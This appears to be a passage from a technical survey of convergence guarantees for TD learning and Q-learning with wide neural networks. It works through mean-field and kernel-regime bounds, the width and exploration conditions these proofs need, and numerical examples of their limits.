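$$D^2=\int\Bigl(\frac{\bar\rho(\theta)}{\rho_0(\theta)}-1\Bigr)^2\rho_0(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

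The proof then follows the shortest path from $\rho_t$ to $\rho^*$. If each unit's output were linear in its weights, the argument of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy would apply, and on-policy TD would reduce half the squared distance at a rate of at least $(1-\gamma)\eta$ times the mean-square value error. The units' curvature adds a correction of at most order $\alpha^2W_2^3+\alpha W_2^2$. Since $W_2$ is of order $1/\alpha$, the correction is also of order $1/\alpha$, and

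$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{W_2(\rho_t,\rho^*)^2}{2}\le -(1-\gamma)\,\eta\,\mathbb E\bigl[(Q(x;\rho_t)-Q^*(x))^2\bigr]+\frac{C\eta}{\alpha}.$$

While the value error is large, the first term is larger than the second and the distance shrinks. It can't fall below zero, so the error can't stay large forever. Integrating over a training time $T$ gives

$$\min_{t\le T}\,\mathbb E\bigl[(Q(x;\rho_t)-Q^*(x))^2\bigr]\le\frac{D^2}{2(1-\gamma)T}+\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)\alpha}.$$

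The first term falls as $1/T$, but more training does not reduce the second. Zhang and colleagues prove a Q-learning theorem of the same form, with an extra condition on the exploration policy.

### How far the features move

The proof gives $C=4B_2D^2(6B_1D+B_r)$, where $B_1$ and $B_2$ bound the first and second derivatives of a unit's output and $B_r$ bounds the reward. If these bounds, the bound on a unit's output and $D$ all equal 1, then $C=28$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the floor is $280/\alpha$. Here $Q^*$ is never larger than 1, so a network that always outputs zero has a mean-square error of at most 1. The bound improves on that only when $\alpha$ exceeds 280.

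| $\alpha$ | Error floor | Distance from initial weights to solution | Kernel-regime width with the same $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 1 | about 0.004 | 78,400 |
| 2,800 | 0.1 | about 0.0004 | 7.8 million |
| 28,000 | 0.01 | about 0.00004 | 780 million |

The initial weights have a typical size of 1, so in every row the solution is very close to where training began. Lowering the error floor tenfold brings it ten times closer. Zhang and colleagues describe this trade-off and argue that their analysis goes beyond the kernel regime, where the movement vanishes as the network widens. They are right, because $\alpha$ doesn't have to grow with $m$. But when $\alpha$ is large enough for a useful bound, the features they call globally optimal in their theorem are almost the same as the random initial ones.

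A solution that needs features very different from the initial ones also has a large $D$. If $\bar\rho$ is the initial Gaussian shifted by a distance of 3, then $D^2=e^9-1\approx8{,}100$ and $C$ is about 17.5 million. The bound then guarantees an improvement over the zero network only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 175 million.

The assumptions on $\bar\rho$ are also stronger than they look. The theorem requires $\bar\rho$ to have positive density at every possible weight vector, and the proof shows that $g$ must then vanish everywhere at the solution. The correlation between the average TD error and a unit's output is therefore the same for all units. Flipping the sign of a unit's output weight flips the sign of this correlation, so it must be zero. If the units are rich enough for universal approximation, an average TD error uncorrelated with all of them must be zero, so $Q^*$ is the true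 Q-function. For such units, the theorem in effect assumes that a weight distribution with finite $D$ represents the true Q-function exactly.

### The best moment of training

The bound is on the minimum error over $t$, so it guarantees a small error at some time before $T$, but not necessarily at $T$. Once the error reaches the floor, the inequality no longer forces the distance to shrink, and the proof doesn't rule out a later rise.

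An engineer can't just save the best network either, because finding it requires knowing each network's distance to $Q^*$, which is unknown. The squared TD error is a biased substitute for that distance when transitions are random.

### The exponential cost of finite width

All of this describes an infinitely wide network. For $m$ units and step size $\epsilon$, Zhang and colleagues bound the additional error, with probability at least $1-\beta$, by

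$$B\,e^{BT}\Bigl(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(m/\beta)}{m}}+\sqrt{\epsilon\,\bigl(p+\log(m/\beta)\bigr)}\Bigr),$$

where $p$ is the number of weights per unit and $B$ is a constant. The exponential arises because the proof compares each real unit with an ideal one that follows the infinite-width equation. A small gap between them changes the unit's velocity, which can widen the gap, and the proof allows for the fastest possible growth throughout training.

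Take $B=1$ and $T=10$, so that $e^{BT}\approx22{,}000$. To keep the width term below 0.1, we need

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\beta)}{m}}\le\frac{0.1}{22{,}000}\approx4.5\times10^{-6},\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ge4.9\times10^{10}\,\log(m/\beta).$$

With a 10% chance of failure, the logarithm is about 30, so the network needs about $1.5\times10^{12}$ units. With five weights per unit, keeping the step-size term below 0.1 requires a step size of $\epsilon\approx6\times10^{-13}$, so a training time of 10 takes about $1.7\times10^{13}$ updates.

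Even this training time is too short, because at $\gamma=0.9$ and $D=1$ the $1/T$ term is still 0.5 at $T=10$ and doesn't fall to 0.1 until $T=50$. Training to $T=50$ requires a width of about $3\times10^{47}$.

$B=1$ is also optimistic, because the proof's worst-case growth rate at $\gamma=0.9$ is about 3.8 per unit of time when the bounds on the units and rewards equal 1. $B$ also depends on $\alpha$, because the network multiplies each unit's deviation by $\alpha$, and the width needed to offset this grows as $\alpha^2$. Lowering the error floor therefore requires both confining the features and widening the network.

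### Correct fixed points without convergence

Agazzi and Lu (2019), in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, studied on-policy TD in both regimes, averaging the updates over the data. For the lazy regime, they multiplied the output of a general smooth model by a large constant $\alpha$. If there are finitely many states and small weight changes can adjust each state's value independently, the error falls exponentially to zero once $\alpha$ is above a threshold. This result holds throughout training, and the weights move by only about $1/\alpha$.

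The threshold can be high because it contains a factor of $192/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 19,200 at $\gamma=0.9$. If the network has fewer weights than states and its initial output is zero, training still converges exponentially for large enough $\alpha$, but to a local solution. The error of that solution is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that of the best linearised fit, plus a term of order $1/\alpha$. Agazzi and Lu note that the divergence in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's nonlinear example therefore does not occur in the lazy regime.

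In the mean-field regime, every fixed point of the infinite-width equation gives exactly the true value function, under technical assumptions. The proof adapts Chizat and Bach's argument for supervised learning, replacing the prediction error with the average TD error.

So if training settles, it settles on the right answer, even if the weights do not stay close to their initial values as Zhang and colleagues' bound requires. But the result does not show that training settles. Agazzi and Lu state that the strongly nonlinear behaviour prevented them from proving stability or convergence. Since TD generally does not steadily reduce a loss, the weight distribution could cycle or diverge.

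### Adding noise and weight decay

Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, proved in October 2026 that mean-field TD does settle if the algorithm is changed. They use a network with $\alpha=1$ and update each unit by

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\eta\bigl(\mathbb E[\delta\,\nabla_\theta\sigma(s;\theta_i)]-\lambda\theta_i\bigr)+\sqrt{2\tau\eta}\;\xi_i .$$

The term $\lambda\theta_i$ is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. The term $\xi_i$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\tau$ sets its strength. The TD part averages over the data instead of using a single sampled transition.

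The proof uses a version of TD in which the target is frozen at the current values. This version is ordinary regression with noise and weight decay, for which the weight distribution is known to converge to a unique optimum at some rate $c$. In real TD, the target changes as the weights change, so the optimum changes too. Let $L$ measure how sensitive the regression problem is to changes in the target. For a fixed policy, $L$ is at most $\gamma$ times the average, over pairs of successive states, of the product of the steepest slopes of a unit's output with respect to its weights at the two states.

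Settai and colleagues prove that if $c>L$, the distribution converges exponentially, at rate $c-L$, to a unique limit, because it approaches the optimum faster than the optimum can move away. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' bound, this theorem covers the end of training, and it doesn't require the weights to stay near their initial values. It also covers off-policy data, because the weight decay and noise provide the stability that on-policy data provide elsewhere.

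The limit is biased, however. If a distribution $\nu$ represents the true values exactly and the data are on-policy, the mean-square error of the limit is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\nu\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,\tfrac{\tau}{\lambda}I)\bigr),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\nu$ is from the Gaussian that noise and weight decay would produce on their own. Reducing $\tau$ doesn't make this bound vanish if $\lambda$ stays fixed. The Gaussian narrows as $\tau$ falls, so the divergence grows about as fast as $1/\tau$.

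Their explicit sufficient condition for convergence makes the problem concrete. It requires

$$\lambda>\bigl(1+(1+\gamma)B_0\bigr)B_2+L,$$

where $B_0$ bounds a unit's output and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Take units of the form $\tanh(b)\tanh(w^\top s+h)$ with inputs of length 1 and $\gamma=0.9$. The threshold for $\lambda$ is then above 6. Weight decay this strong leaves a unit without noise only one resting point, at zero weights, whatever the TD errors are. As $\tau$ shrinks, all the units collapse to that point and the value estimate goes to zero at every state. The condition guarantees stability, but with little noise it does so by erasing what the network has learned.

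The general condition $c>L$ is less strict, and Settai and colleagues note that better estimates of $c$ would extend the theorem to weaker weight decay. They also extend it to soft Q-learning with data from a fixed distribution. Soft Q-learning replaces the maximum over next actions with a smooth approximation. For finite tasks, the error bound contains the factor $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt{d_{\min}})$, where $d_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $d_{\min}=0.001$, this factor is about 316.

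The theorem describes an infinitely wide network in continuous time, and Settai and colleagues leave finite widths, finite step sizes and sampled transitions to future work. They ran finite networks on Asterix and Breakout, two of the simplified Atari games in MinAtar, to evaluate fixed, pretrained policies. On Asterix, the squared TD error of plain TD fell and then rose again, and regularisation suppressed the rise. Plain TD was already stable on Breakout. Adding noise on top of weight decay made only a modest difference, so the experiments support weight decay more than the full algorithm. The experiments don't test the condition $c>L$, because Settai and colleagues estimated neither quantity.

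### Learning quadratic features at finite width

A second recent paper, *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), starts from finite networks. It constructs tasks with $H$ stages in which rewards and transitions depend on unknown quadratic functions of a $d$-dimensional observation. A separate ReLU network estimates the Q-function at each stage. Each network starts with an output of zero, and all its weights are trained.

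Li and colleagues' first result concerns a single TD update. If the target contains a strong enough quadratic signal, the update moves the hidden weights so that the features correlate with that signal. They then compared this with an update on the same data that changes only the output weights and biases. With unlimited data and width, the full update responds $2(d+1)$ times as strongly to the quadratic signal, or 22 times at $d=10$. With enough samples and units, its prediction error is also strictly smaller.

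Their analysis of many updates uses a narrower family of tasks, with two actions and a reward that depends on the action only at the last stage. The agent acts at random during training, so the true Q-function of this random policy is constant at all earlier stages. The signal reaches those stages through the maximum in the Q-learning target. If the estimates for the two actions at the next stage are $c+\beta g$ and $c-\beta g$, where $g$ is a quadratic feature and $\beta>0$, their maximum is $c+\beta|g|$. The distribution of $g$ is skewed, so $|g|$ is correlated with $g$, which gives the previous stage a signal to learn from.

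The networks don't need to finish learning one stage before the next begins. Li and colleagues take one gradient step between copies of the target and prove that, after $K$ updates, the prediction error is at most

$$e^{-\lambda_2K/(16H)}+\text{sampling and width errors},$$

where $\lambda_2$ is of order $1/d$. The error excludes a constant shift at each stage, which doesn't affect the choice of action. The width error grows only polynomially with $K$, so the exponential factor of the mean-field bound is absent.

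It is absent because the hidden weights barely move. The output scale is $1/\sqrt m$, and the proof shows that each unit's input weights move by at most $6(K/H)\sqrt{d/m}$, which vanishes as the network widens. The advantage of the full update is also a property of the tangent kernel at initialisation. On quadratic patterns, the part of the kernel that comes from the input weights is $2d+1$ times as large as the part from the output weights. The paper therefore explains in detail how useful features emerge within the kernel regime, but leaves open what happens when units move far.

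The tasks are also easier than one would expect from their $H$ stages, because early actions have little effect. With $d=10$ and the smallest version of the construction, the choice of action changes the optimal value by at most about 0.12 at the last stage and about 0.0003 one stage earlier. The difference shrinks by a factor of at least 480 with each further step back.

The theorem also assumes a large amount of data. At $d=10$, about $10^{14}H$ episodes are sufficient for the policy guarantee, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The corresponding network width is of order $10^{15}$.

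### Whether polynomial width could be enough for TD

In supervised learning, the exponential factor is not always necessary. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) proved in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* that a width polynomial in the training time and input dimension can be enough for a network to follow its mean-field limit. In their main example, the label depends on one direction of a $d$-dimensional input, and training takes a time of order $d^{k/2}$, where $k\ge4$ measures how hard the direction is to detect. At $d=20$ and $k=4$, this time is about 400, ignoring constants, so a factor exponential in it would be about $e^{400}$, which exceeds $10^{173}$. Their result replaces this factor with a power of $d$ whose exponent is proportional to $k$.

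They follow the gap $\Delta_i$ between each real unit and its ideal counterpart. Leaving out the error from finite data, it obeys approximately

$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt}\approx D_i\Delta_i-\frac1m\sum_jH_{ij}\Delta_j+O\Bigl(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Bigr).$$

The matrix $D_i$ describes how a unit's velocity changes with its own position, and $H_{ij}$ describes how unit $j$ affects unit $i$. The usual proof assumes that both terms widen the gap as fast as they can. Glasgow and colleagues show that in their example $D_i$ is at most a constant times the unit's speed, so the growth it causes depends on how far the unit travels, not on how long it takes. They also require that units be stable near the solution and that disturbing one unit affect the others by at most order $1/T$ on average.

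The interaction term helps in supervised learning. Let $u(x)$ be the first-order change in the network's output that the gaps cause. For squared error, the interaction changes the total squared gap at a rate proportional to $-\mathbb E[u(x)^2]$, which is never positive. The TD target moves with the weights too, so for TD the corresponding quantity is

$$-\mathbb E\bigl[u(x)^2-\gamma\,u(x)u(x')\bigr].$$

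On-policy, this quantity is at most $-(1-\gamma)\mathbb E[u(x)^2]$, by the same argument that shows linear TD converges. The interaction still pulls the gaps together, so a polynomial-width theorem for on-policy TD is plausible.

Extending Glasgow and colleagues' analysis to TD would need a new proof. The matrix of interactions in their analysis is symmetric and positive semi-definite, but for TD it is generally not symmetric. They also assume that a network with finitely many units generates the labels. Finally, their stability condition involves the time the infinite-width equation takes to converge, and no such time is known for mean-field TD without added noise and weight decay.

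Adding noise is another route to a guarantee. Glasgow and colleagues point out that existing supervised proofs with noise replace exponential width with exponential training time, because the relaxation rate can be exponentially small. For TD, Settai and colleagues' theorem requires that rate to exceed $L$, so the guarantee would not hold if the rate were very small.

With off-policy data, the interaction can lose even its helpful sign, as in the two-state example where 90% of the updates come from state 1. It then pushes the real units further from their ideal counterparts, and the exponential growth in the bound can actually occur.

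## What the proofs require of exploration

The wide-network proofs for Q-learning need two assumptions to control the mismatch between the actions the agent takes and the highest-valued actions in its target. The first is that a single fixed behaviour policy collects all the data. The second, called the greedy-action condition here, is that this policy takes the highest-valued actions often enough.

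An agent that explores on-policy violates the fixed-policy assumption. The greedy-action condition excludes most agents with a high discount factor, even if their behaviour policy never changes.

### The greedy-action condition

Cai and colleagues impose the condition on linearised networks inside their ball, and Zhang and colleagues impose it on infinitely wide networks in their mean-field analysis. For some $\kappa>0$ and any two functions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ in the class, it requires

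$$\mathbb E\bigl[(Q_1(s,a)-Q_2(s,a))^2\bigr]\ \ge\ (\gamma+\kappa)^2\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(\max_b Q_1(s,b)-\max_b Q_2(s,b)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Both averages use the behaviour policy's long-run distribution. The left side compares the two functions at the actions the agent takes, and the right side compares their highest values in each state.

To see why this helps, let $d(s,a)$ be the current estimate minus the projected solution, and let $g(s)$ be the difference between their highest values in state $s$. In the linearised model, the average update changes half the squared distance to the solution at a rate proportional to

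$$-\mathbb E[d(s,a)^2]+\gamma\,\mathbb E[d(s,a)\,g(s')].$$

The next state $s'$ has the same distribution as $s$, so the condition and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bound the second term by $\gamma/(\gamma+\kappa)$ times $\mathbb E[d^2]$. The distance therefore shrinks at a rate of at least $\kappa/(\gamma+\kappa)$ times the mean-square error.

This factor replaces the $1-\gamma$ of on-policy TD, and it is usually smaller. If the class contains two functions that differ by a constant, the condition requires $\gamma+\kappa\le1$, so the factor is at most $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the factor is 0.011, and the error bounds contain a factor of 91, compared with 10 for on-policy TD.

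Xu and Gu write their condition, given earlier in terms of mean squares, with covariance matrices. With the initial gradient $\phi$ and the constant $\alpha>1$ as before, it requires for every weight vector $\theta$

$$\Sigma_\pi-\alpha\gamma^2\,\Sigma_\pi^*(\theta)\succ0 .$$

Here $\Sigma_\pi$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the actions the behaviour policy takes, and $\Sigma_\pi^*(\theta)$ is the same average over the actions that maximise $|\theta^\top\phi(s,b)|$. With $\alpha=(1+\kappa/\gamma)^2$, this condition implies the one used by Cai and colleagues, because the maximum values of two functions can't differ by more than the functions differ at some action. Xu and Gu therefore describe the condition of Cai and colleagues as slightly weaker.

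As written, the strict inequality never holds for their ReLU networks. Scaling one layer up slightly and the next down by the same proportion leaves the output unchanged to first order, so both matrices give zero in that direction. Replacing the strict inequality with $\succeq$ fixes this, and the proof works equally well.

The condition comes from work on linear features. *Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Melo and Ribeiro, 2007) gave conditions under which Q-learning converges with probability one when the learning policy is fixed. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) extended Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's analysis of TD to several variants of Q-learning. Xu and Gu trace their covariance condition to this 2008 paper. Cai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both call their versions of the condition strong, but knew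 of no weaker one, even for linear Q-learning.

### Why the discount factor must be below $1/\sqrt K$

Suppose two functions in the class differ only at action $b$, where they differ by 1 in every state, and $b$ is the highest-valued action under both. The left side of the condition is then the probability that the behaviour policy takes $b$, and the right side is $(\gamma+\kappa)^2$. The policy must therefore take $b$ more than $\gamma^2$ of the time, which is 81% at $\gamma=0.9$.

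If the network can represent such a pair for each of $K$ actions, the policy must take every one of them more than $\gamma^2$ of the time. The probabilities sum to 1, so $K\gamma^2<1$ and

$$\gamma<\frac{1}{\sqrt K}.$$

Uniform exploration achieves this limit. The squared difference between the two functions' highest values is at most their largest squared difference at any action, which is at most $K$ times the average over actions. No other fixed policy can do better, because it would take some action less than $1/K$ of the time.

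For this limit to apply, the network only needs to be able to raise the value of one action without changing the others. A network with a separate output for each action can do this by changing a single bias.

If the policy isn't uniform and the network can also adjust single states, $\gamma$ must be below $\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the smallest probability the policy gives to any action in any state. For example, a policy that is ε-greedy with respect to a fixed, older network, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and four actions, takes each non-greedy action with probability 0.025, so $\gamma$ must be below about 0.16.

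The table compares these limits with the $2/(1+K)$ that Sirignano and Spiliopoulos derived for uniform exploration, and with the discount factor above which divergence is possible.

| Actions $K$ | Greedy-action condition, uniform policy: $1/\sqrt K$ | Sirignano and Spiliopoulos: $2/(1+K)$ | Greedy-action condition, fixed ε-greedy policy, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Divergence possible above $2/(1+\sqrt K)$ |
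|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

The last column comes from a single state with $K$ actions that all lead back to it with zero reward. Let the agent choose uniformly, and let the kernel be close to $vv^\top$, where $v$ is 1 for the highest-valued action and $\gamma/2$ for the others. (Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix makes the kernel positive definite.) In the infinite-width equation, values proportional to $v$ then change at a rate close to a positive multiple of

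$$\frac{(K-1)\gamma^2}{4}-(1-\gamma),$$

which is positive when $\gamma>2/(1+\sqrt K)$. With four actions and uniform exploration, a guarantee that covers every positive definite kernel therefore can't extend past $\gamma=0.67$.

Learning can converge even when the condition fails. A table can represent any Q-function, so it fails the condition whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $1/\sqrt K$, yet tabular Q-learning converges for every $\gamma$ below 1. The condition ignores how strongly an update at one input affects the values at others, which is how a table differs from the kernel in the example.

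### More width makes the condition harder to meet

A model whose actions share most of their weights can satisfy the condition at a higher discount. In an example with one state, two actions and a uniform policy, a single weight $w$ gives the actions values of $w$ and $0.9w$. Two such functions that differ by 1 at the first action differ by 0.9 at the second, so the mean-square difference is $(1+0.81)/2=0.905$ and the condition holds for $\gamma$ up to about 0.95. Adding a second weight that affects only one of the actions lowers the limit to 0.71, however small that weight's feature is.

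Widening the network adds such weights. The finite-width proofs need a wide network to keep the linearisation error small, but a wider network can represent more functions, and the greedy-action condition must hold for every pair of them. In the infinite-width limit with a positive definite kernel, the linearised model can change the value of any state-action pair independently, so the limits in the table apply in full. A theorem that assumes both a very wide network and the greedy-action condition therefore applies mostly to short-sighted agents.

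If the ball in the theorem of Cai and colleagues has a radius so small that no network inside it changes the highest-valued action in any state, only those actions need a probability above $\gamma^2$. A policy that is ε-greedy with respect to the initial network, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and four actions, takes them 92.5% of the time and satisfies the condition at $\gamma=0.9$. But such a small ball isn't useful, because training then can't change which action has the highest value in any state.

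Soft Q-learning relaxes the condition but makes the target less accurate. Zhang and colleagues replace the maximum with $\beta\log\mathbb E_b[\exp(Q(s,b)/\beta)]$, where $b$ is uniformly random, and assume the matching condition. If there are two actions whose values never differ by more than the temperature $\beta$, the target weights the better action by at most 0.73, and the limit for uniform exploration rises from 0.71 to about 0.91. But the target also undervalues the better next action by up to $0.38\beta$ at each step. At $\gamma=0.9$ this error can add up to $3.4\beta$, more than three times the largest difference between the actions' values.

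### What changes when the agent follows its own network

With on-policy exploration, the sampling distribution $\mu$ in the infinite-width equation becomes $\mu_Q$, which depends on the current values. Under ε-greedy exploration, $\mu_Q$ depends on those values only through which action has the highest value in each state. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) points out that the agent's transition probabilities are therefore constant over regions of weight space and change abruptly at the boundaries. A task with 20 states and four actions has $4^{20}$ possible greedy policies, or about a trillion.

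The derivation of the infinite-width equation replaces the transitions in each short block of training with their long-run average. This step fails near a tie between two actions, where a tiny change in the values can switch the policy, so a block no longer has a single long-run average.

An example without bootstrapping shows that this matters even if the greedy-action condition holds. It has one state, two actions with estimated values $w$ and $2w$, and $\gamma=0$. The true rewards are 1 for the first action and $-1$ for the second. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent takes the action it currently values more 95% of the time.

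If $w$ is positive, the agent prefers the second action and mostly observes a reward of $-1$. The best fit to these data is $w=-0.48$, so learning pushes $w$ below zero. The agent then prefers the first action and mostly observes a reward of 1. The best fit is now $w=0.74$, so learning pushes $w$ back up. The weight hovers around zero while the policy keeps switching, and the agent takes the worse action a third of the time. Under any fixed policy, $w$ would settle at one value.

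Swapping the two rewards produces a different failure, in which the sign of the initial weight determines whether the agent learns the best policy or the worst. If $w$ starts negative, the agent mostly takes the first action, which now gives a reward of $-1$, and $w$ settles at $-0.74$. The estimates are then $-0.74$ and $-1.48$, so the agent keeps choosing the worse action. If $w$ starts positive, it settles at $0.48$ and the agent chooses the better action.

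*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) explains such behaviour for Q-learning and SARSA with linear features. It uses a differential inclusion, which is a differential equation that allows a set of velocities at some points instead of a single one. Where the greedy policy is constant, the velocity is the usual average update. At a boundary between two such regions, any weighted average of the velocities on the two sides is allowed. In the first example, the velocities on either side of $w=0$ point towards each other, and one of their weighted averages is zero, so the weight can stay there.

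SARSA uses the agent's actual next action in the target, so its data come from the policy it is evaluating. It doesn't need the greedy-action condition, and by Gordon's theorem its weights stay bounded. But at $\gamma=0$ SARSA and Q-learning are the same algorithm, so both examples apply to SARSA too, and it can still oscillate or converge to a bad policy.

These two failures occur because the single weight can't fit both rewards, so the best fit depends on how often the agent takes each action. A very wide network removes this cause. In the infinite-width limit with a positive definite kernel, the optimal Q-function is the only resting point for any positive sampling weights. These include the averaged weights at a tie, so the result also holds with on-policy exploration. It does not show whether the values reach that point.

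### On-policy exploration keeps the values bounded

Following its own greedy actions can even make the agent's learning more stable. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* analyses ε-greedy exploration with arguments similar to those for on-policy TD, and a short calculation in the same spirit gives an explicit limit. The agent takes its current highest-valued action with probability $p=1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$. The mean square of $Q(s,a)$ over the agent's own data is therefore at least $p$ times the mean square of the highest value. For a linear model with rewards of size at most $R$, half the squared length of the weight vector then changes at a rate of at most a positive multiple of

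$$-\Bigl(1-\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt p}\Bigr)\mathbb E[Q^2]+R\sqrt{\mathbb E[Q^2]} .$$

If $\gamma<\sqrt p$, the average update shrinks the weights whenever the values are large enough. With four actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this allows any $\gamma$ below 0.96, compared with 0.16 for a fixed ε-greedy policy. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=1$, the weights shrink once the root-mean-square value exceeds about 15.6, while the true values are at most 10. At $\gamma=0.99$, the condition requires $\varepsilon$ to be below about 0.026. The limit on $\gamma$ is highest when the agent explores least, whereas with a fixed policy it is highest under uniform exploration.

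The calculation also applies to the infinite-width equation if the network starts at zero, with $\tfrac12Q^\top A^{-1}Q$ in place of half the squared length of the weights. It covers the earlier one-state example with two actions and $\gamma=0.95$, where the values grew without bound under uniform exploration. If the agent follows its own ε-greedy policy with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit on $\gamma$ rises to 0.97, so the values shrink to zero. The uniform exploration that Sirignano and Spiliopoulos assumed for their proofs is therefore part of the reason this example diverges.

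Actual updates are random and correlated, so a proof can't rely on the average update alone. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$*, proved that the weights of unmodified linear Q-learning converge in mean square to a bounded set, and gave a convergence rate. They credit Meyn (2024) with an earlier proof that the weights eventually stay bounded with probability one. Neither result assumes that the behaviour policy is close to optimal.

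Liu and colleagues use an ε-softmax policy with an adaptive temperature. A softmax policy gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities that change smoothly with the weights, so the sampling distribution doesn't jump as it does under ε-greedy exploration. Their theorem requires neither a fixed policy nor the greedy-action condition, but it covers only linear features. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it only places the weights in a bounded set, where they can still oscillate or produce a poor policy.

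Boundedness is easier to prove than convergence because the agent tests its overestimates more often than its underestimates. If the highest estimate in a state is too high, the excess is at most the error at the action the agent currently prefers, which it takes 92.5% of the time in the four-action example. If the highest estimate is too low, the shortfall is at most the error at the action that is actually best. The agent may take that action only 2.5% of the time, and updates elsewhere can keep its estimate low.

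### Deep Q-networks that start near the answer

*On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves convergence for finite-width neural networks when the exploration policy changes during training. At the start of each training round, the agent copies its network and uses the copy to choose ε-greedy actions and compute targets until the round ends. The behaviour policy therefore changes only between rounds, which avoids abrupt changes during an update.

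The theorem assumes that some weights $W^*$ of the same network represent the optimal Q-function exactly. It also treats the training samples in each round as independent draws from the current policy's stationary distribution. If the network starts close enough to $W^*$ and $\varepsilon$ falls on a suitable schedule, each round multiplies the distance to $W^*$ by at most

$$\gamma+c\,(1-\gamma),\qquad 0<c\le(1-\gamma)^2,$$

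until the error reaches a floor of order $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the size of the buffer that holds the samples. The constant $c$ sets the level of exploration. A higher level lets the network start further from $W^*$ but slows convergence.

This tradeoff is tiny in the theorem. At $\gamma=0.9$, $c$ is at most 0.01, so the factor is between 0.9 and 0.901. The schedule for $\varepsilon$ also depends on the distance to $W^*$, which the agent doesn't know. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest replacing this distance with a bound that shrinks geometrically, but the bound still requires the initial distance.

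The assumption about the starting weights is far more restrictive. At width $m$, the theorem requires them to be within a distance of order $\rho\lVert W^*\rVert/m$ of $W^*$, where $\rho$ is the smallest mean-square change in the output, to first order, when the weights move a unit distance from $W^*$. A network with one hidden layer and $d$ inputs has $md$ weights, and its squared gradient norm is at most $1/m$, so $\rho$ is at most $1/(m^2d)$. For $m=100$ and $d=10$, ignoring constants, the starting weights must be within about $10^{-7}\lVert W^*\rVert$ of $W^*$, and the buffer, whose required size grows as $m^3d/\rho^2$, must hold at least $10^{17}$ samples.

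With more than one hidden layer, $\rho$ is zero, because scaling one layer up and the next down leaves the output unchanged. As stated, the theorem then covers only a network that starts at $W^*$. With one hidden layer, the assumption that the network can represent the optimal Q-function is also very restrictive, because the output is an average of ReLU units without output weights and so is always a nonnegative convex function of the input.

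Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested exploration schedules on the Atari game Pong, with a convolutional network. Lowering $\varepsilon$ gradually from 1 to 0.01 gave the best scores. An agent with $\varepsilon=0$ learned fastest at first but ended with the worst and least stable results. These results support the common practice of reducing exploration during training, but the theorem's effect of at most 0.001 per round is too small to explain them.

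The paper addresses a behaviour policy that changes with a nonlinear network, a case the wide-network theorems for Q-learning exclude. But it does so only very close to the solution, where the greedy action is usually already the best one.

### Infinitely many fixed features without the condition

*Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, August 2026) keeps the behaviour policy fixed but removes the greedy-action condition by changing the update. The model has a coefficient $\theta_\ell$ for each of possibly infinitely many features $\ell$. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of these coefficients, with nonnegative weights that add up to at most 1.

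The usual semi-gradient update compares the target with the model's Q-value. Wang's update compares it with each coefficient separately:

$$\theta_\ell\leftarrow\theta_\ell+\eta\,k_\ell(s,a)\Bigl[r+\gamma\max_bQ(s',b)-\theta_\ell\Bigr],$$

where $k_\ell(s,a)$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how relevant the pair is to feature $\ell$. With a small enough step size, each coefficient moves part of the way to the target. If rewards are at most 1 in size, neither the coefficients nor the targets can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ in size.

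At the fixed point, each coefficient is a weighted average of the Bellman targets. Neither this averaging nor converting the coefficients back into Q-values can increase the largest gap between two functions. The combined operation therefore keeps the Bellman operator's contraction factor $\gamma$, as in the tabular case. The convergence theorem allows every $\gamma$ below 1 and any number of actions. It requires the distribution of state-action pairs under the fixed policy to approach its long-run limit at a uniform rate, and every feature to have an average relevance above some positive constant.

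Width adds little to the estimation error in this theorem. After $n$ updates, the error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, and it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of distinct features. Wang applies the result to a wide pretrained network in which only the output layer learns, and counts units with nearly identical responses as one feature.

Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. In Wang's formula for the pretrained network, the Q-value is the average over units of each unit's coefficient times its activation, divided by the largest possible activation. If the average activation is 20% of the largest at every input, the reward is always 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, then the fixed point satisfies $Q=0.2(1+0.9Q)$, so the agent learns a value of 0.24 where the true value is 10. Dividing by the total activation at each input would remove this shrinkage and preserve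 the contraction, but the estimates would still be averages of averages, so they would blur sharp differences between states.

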